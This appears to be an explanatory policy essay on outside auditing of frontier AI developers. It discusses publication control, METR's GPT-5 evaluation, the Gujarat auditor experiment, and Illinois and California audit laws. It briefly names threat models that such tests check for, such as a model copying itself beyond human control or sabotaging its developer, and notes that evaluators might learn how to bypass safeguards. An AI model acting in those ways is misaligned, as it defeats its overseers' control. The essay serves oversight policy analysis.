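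Control over publication may matter as much as money. Outsiders can freely publish their tests of GPT-5.5 after its release, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish results from testing before release. OpenAI also has the final say over what its system card includes about their work, so a reader who sees three reassuring summaries can't tell whether a tester also found something alarming.

METR's August 2025 evaluation of an earlier model, GPT-5, shows how much a tester may have to rely on the company's word. METR ran its own tests and could read the model's reasoning, but it relied on OpenAI to confirm a list of facts about the model and its training that METR couldn't observe. This arrangement is close to AAL-1, in which the auditor combines a few weeks of testing with the company's own statements. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research,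 copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account.

Outside testing can also come too late. OpenAI says its staff were using GPT-5.5 widely before outside testers had finished, so outsiders had largely not examined the risks of that period. A model that can break into computers or sabotage research could do so while only staff are using it. According to the institute's grading sheet, outside tests of Meta's Muse Spark finished before broad internal use, but elsewhere the institute calls OpenAI the only company to disclose this timing.

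Embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company while it develops its models, might solve part of this problem. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed his company to accepting them whether or not others did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see tests as they happened, including any that the company might later leave out of its system card. But both pledges are voluntary, and their value will depend on whether evaluators can see everything relevant and publish bad news, and on who can dismiss them.

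### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how auditors' incentives affect their findings comes from Gujarat. The state required certain heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

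The researchers left about half the plants under the old system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians recheck some of the auditors' readings. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine solids such as soot). Rechecks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, much as a suspicious number of Los Angeles restaurants scored exactly 90. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit.

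Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation in readings, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The limits hadn't changed, so the plants probably cut their emissions because the regulator was now more likely to learn how much they polluted. This is much stronger evidence that outside checks can change conduct than anything available for AI companies.

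The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Similar audits may also work less well for AI. Gujarat's auditors could measure pollution with instruments and compare the readings with legal limits, and the regulator could punish plants severely, even by closing them. An honest auditor of an AI company could still struggle to judge how dangerous a model is, or which score is too high.

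Even so, outside testers of AI models work under conditions similar to those of auditors in Gujarat's old system. The company usually chooses them, offers to pay them and influences what they publish. Even without a bribe, an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

### What new audit rules ask auditors to judge

Illinois has gone further than California or New York by requiring audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, developers above the same revenue and computing limits as in California must hire an independent auditor every year.

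The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That section largely matches California's SB 53, including the duty for companies to follow their own frameworks. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company published. In the report, the auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail.

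Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to showing that they are "actually operating as intended". That would be a real improvement for the first two claims, because an auditor could discover that a company had skipped a promised test or misstated the result.

Birch, the invented company with the 20-question biology test, could still pass, because its process operates exactly as the company intended. The law requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but these cover the auditor's own work and don't specify how Birch should test a model.

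An Illinois auditor could address the quality of Birch's test in two indirect ways. As in California, Birch would be open to challenge if it overstated what its test had ruled out. If Birch's framework promised to follow a published standard for testing, the auditor could also hold it to that standard. But the law requires Birch only to describe its approach to incorporating such standards, not to adopt a particular one.

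California's SB 813 comes closer to an outside standard, but no company has to use it. The state must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An applicant must propose its benchmarks and methods, and the state must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable ways to measure them. A designated organisation could therefore tell Birch that its test was inadequate, regardless of what Birch had committed to in its framework.

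The law expressly doesn't require anyone to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. A company might volunteer because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. But a company with a weak test could decline an audit, and one with a mediocre test could look for the most lenient verifier, since verifiers propose their own methods. The state could prevent the worst cases by refusing to designate verifiers with poor methods.

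Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party assessments of AI safety risks in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Illinois had made audits mandatory two months earlier, though it gave auditors a narrower question to answer.

California's AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public registry of auditors by 2029, after which unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest, and the public can report misconduct. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. In the final version, that restriction applies while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later still has a reason to please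 it.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to terms covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so nobody can use it to force a company to accept a demanding auditor or an outside standard for its tests.

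| Rule | Must a company have an audit? | What would the auditor judge its tests against? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, every year from 2028 | Mainly the company's own framework |
| SB 813 (California) | No | Methods that the verifier proposes when it applies to the state |
| AB 1405 (California) | No; it regulates those who conduct audits | No testing standard; its rules concern the auditor's conduct |
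| White House accord | Only as a voluntary commitment | No standard that anyone can enforce |

Illinois requires an audit but sets a weak standard for it. California's standard may be stronger, but the state doesn't require an audit. A state could combine the compulsory audit with the stronger standard by making large developers hire a designated verifier, which would have to judge whether the tests could have found the danger. That verifier could at least fail Birch, although deciding what counts as a good test would still be hard.

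### Costs, secrets and capture

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue can probably afford a serious audit, but a small company might not be able to, which is a good reason to limit the requirement to developers of the most capable models. Regulating the auditors would add to the cost. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

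Security is a more serious objection. Evaluators who can retrain a model or study its filters may learn how to get around its safeguards, and attackers could use that knowledge if it leaked. Log-probabilities can reveal commercially valuable details, such as a model's size. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

Other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, escorted visits and rooms where auditors can read documents but not remove them. *Expanding External Access* argues that such measures can probably make deeper access safe enough, though they take staff time. Illinois lets companies restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to work on site. Those limits are reasonable for dangerous biological material, but they could make it hard to rescore thousands of transcripts unless the company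 provides a secure computer for the work.

The public will see less than the auditor does. In Illinois, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the state is also guaranteed only a redacted copy. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. A regulator who suspected the company had redacted too much would have to pursue the matter without being sure of seeing the redacted passages.

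A shortage of qualified people may be harder to overcome than the cost. One audit could require experts in biology, computer security and machine learning, and few organisations employ all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work together or hire specialists as subcontractors. They also want an accreditation programme and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. Compulsory audits could attract more people to the field, but if demand grows faster than expertise, companies may end up with auditors who can check little more than paperwork.

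Having few clients also makes auditors more likely to be captured, meaning they come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the findings and bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But the company can still hire a different auditor the next year. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year and expects to keep the contract for four more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, issuing it costs the auditor an expected $2 million in fees.

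Assigning and paying auditors centrally, as in Gujarat, would remove most of that pressure. A company could fairly object to giving its secrets to someone it hadn't chosen, and a random draw from a short list might pick an auditor with the wrong expertise. The state could reduce both problems by drawing only from auditors who had passed security checks and worked on the relevant risks.

Timing limits what even a well-paid, independent auditor can achieve. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its models, so they want major releases and serious incidents to trigger new reviews. The Illinois law requires one audit a year and doesn't require companies to wait for it before releasing a model. A company that released a model every two months could have several in use before the auditor looked at the tests.

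Random rechecks would be easier to add than a new system for choosing auditors. Each year, a regulator could pick a few finished audits and pay a second team to repeat part of the work, including some of the model tests. The first auditor wouldn't know in advance which audits the regulator would pick. Because there are only a handful of large developers, the regulator could afford to recheck a large share of their audits.
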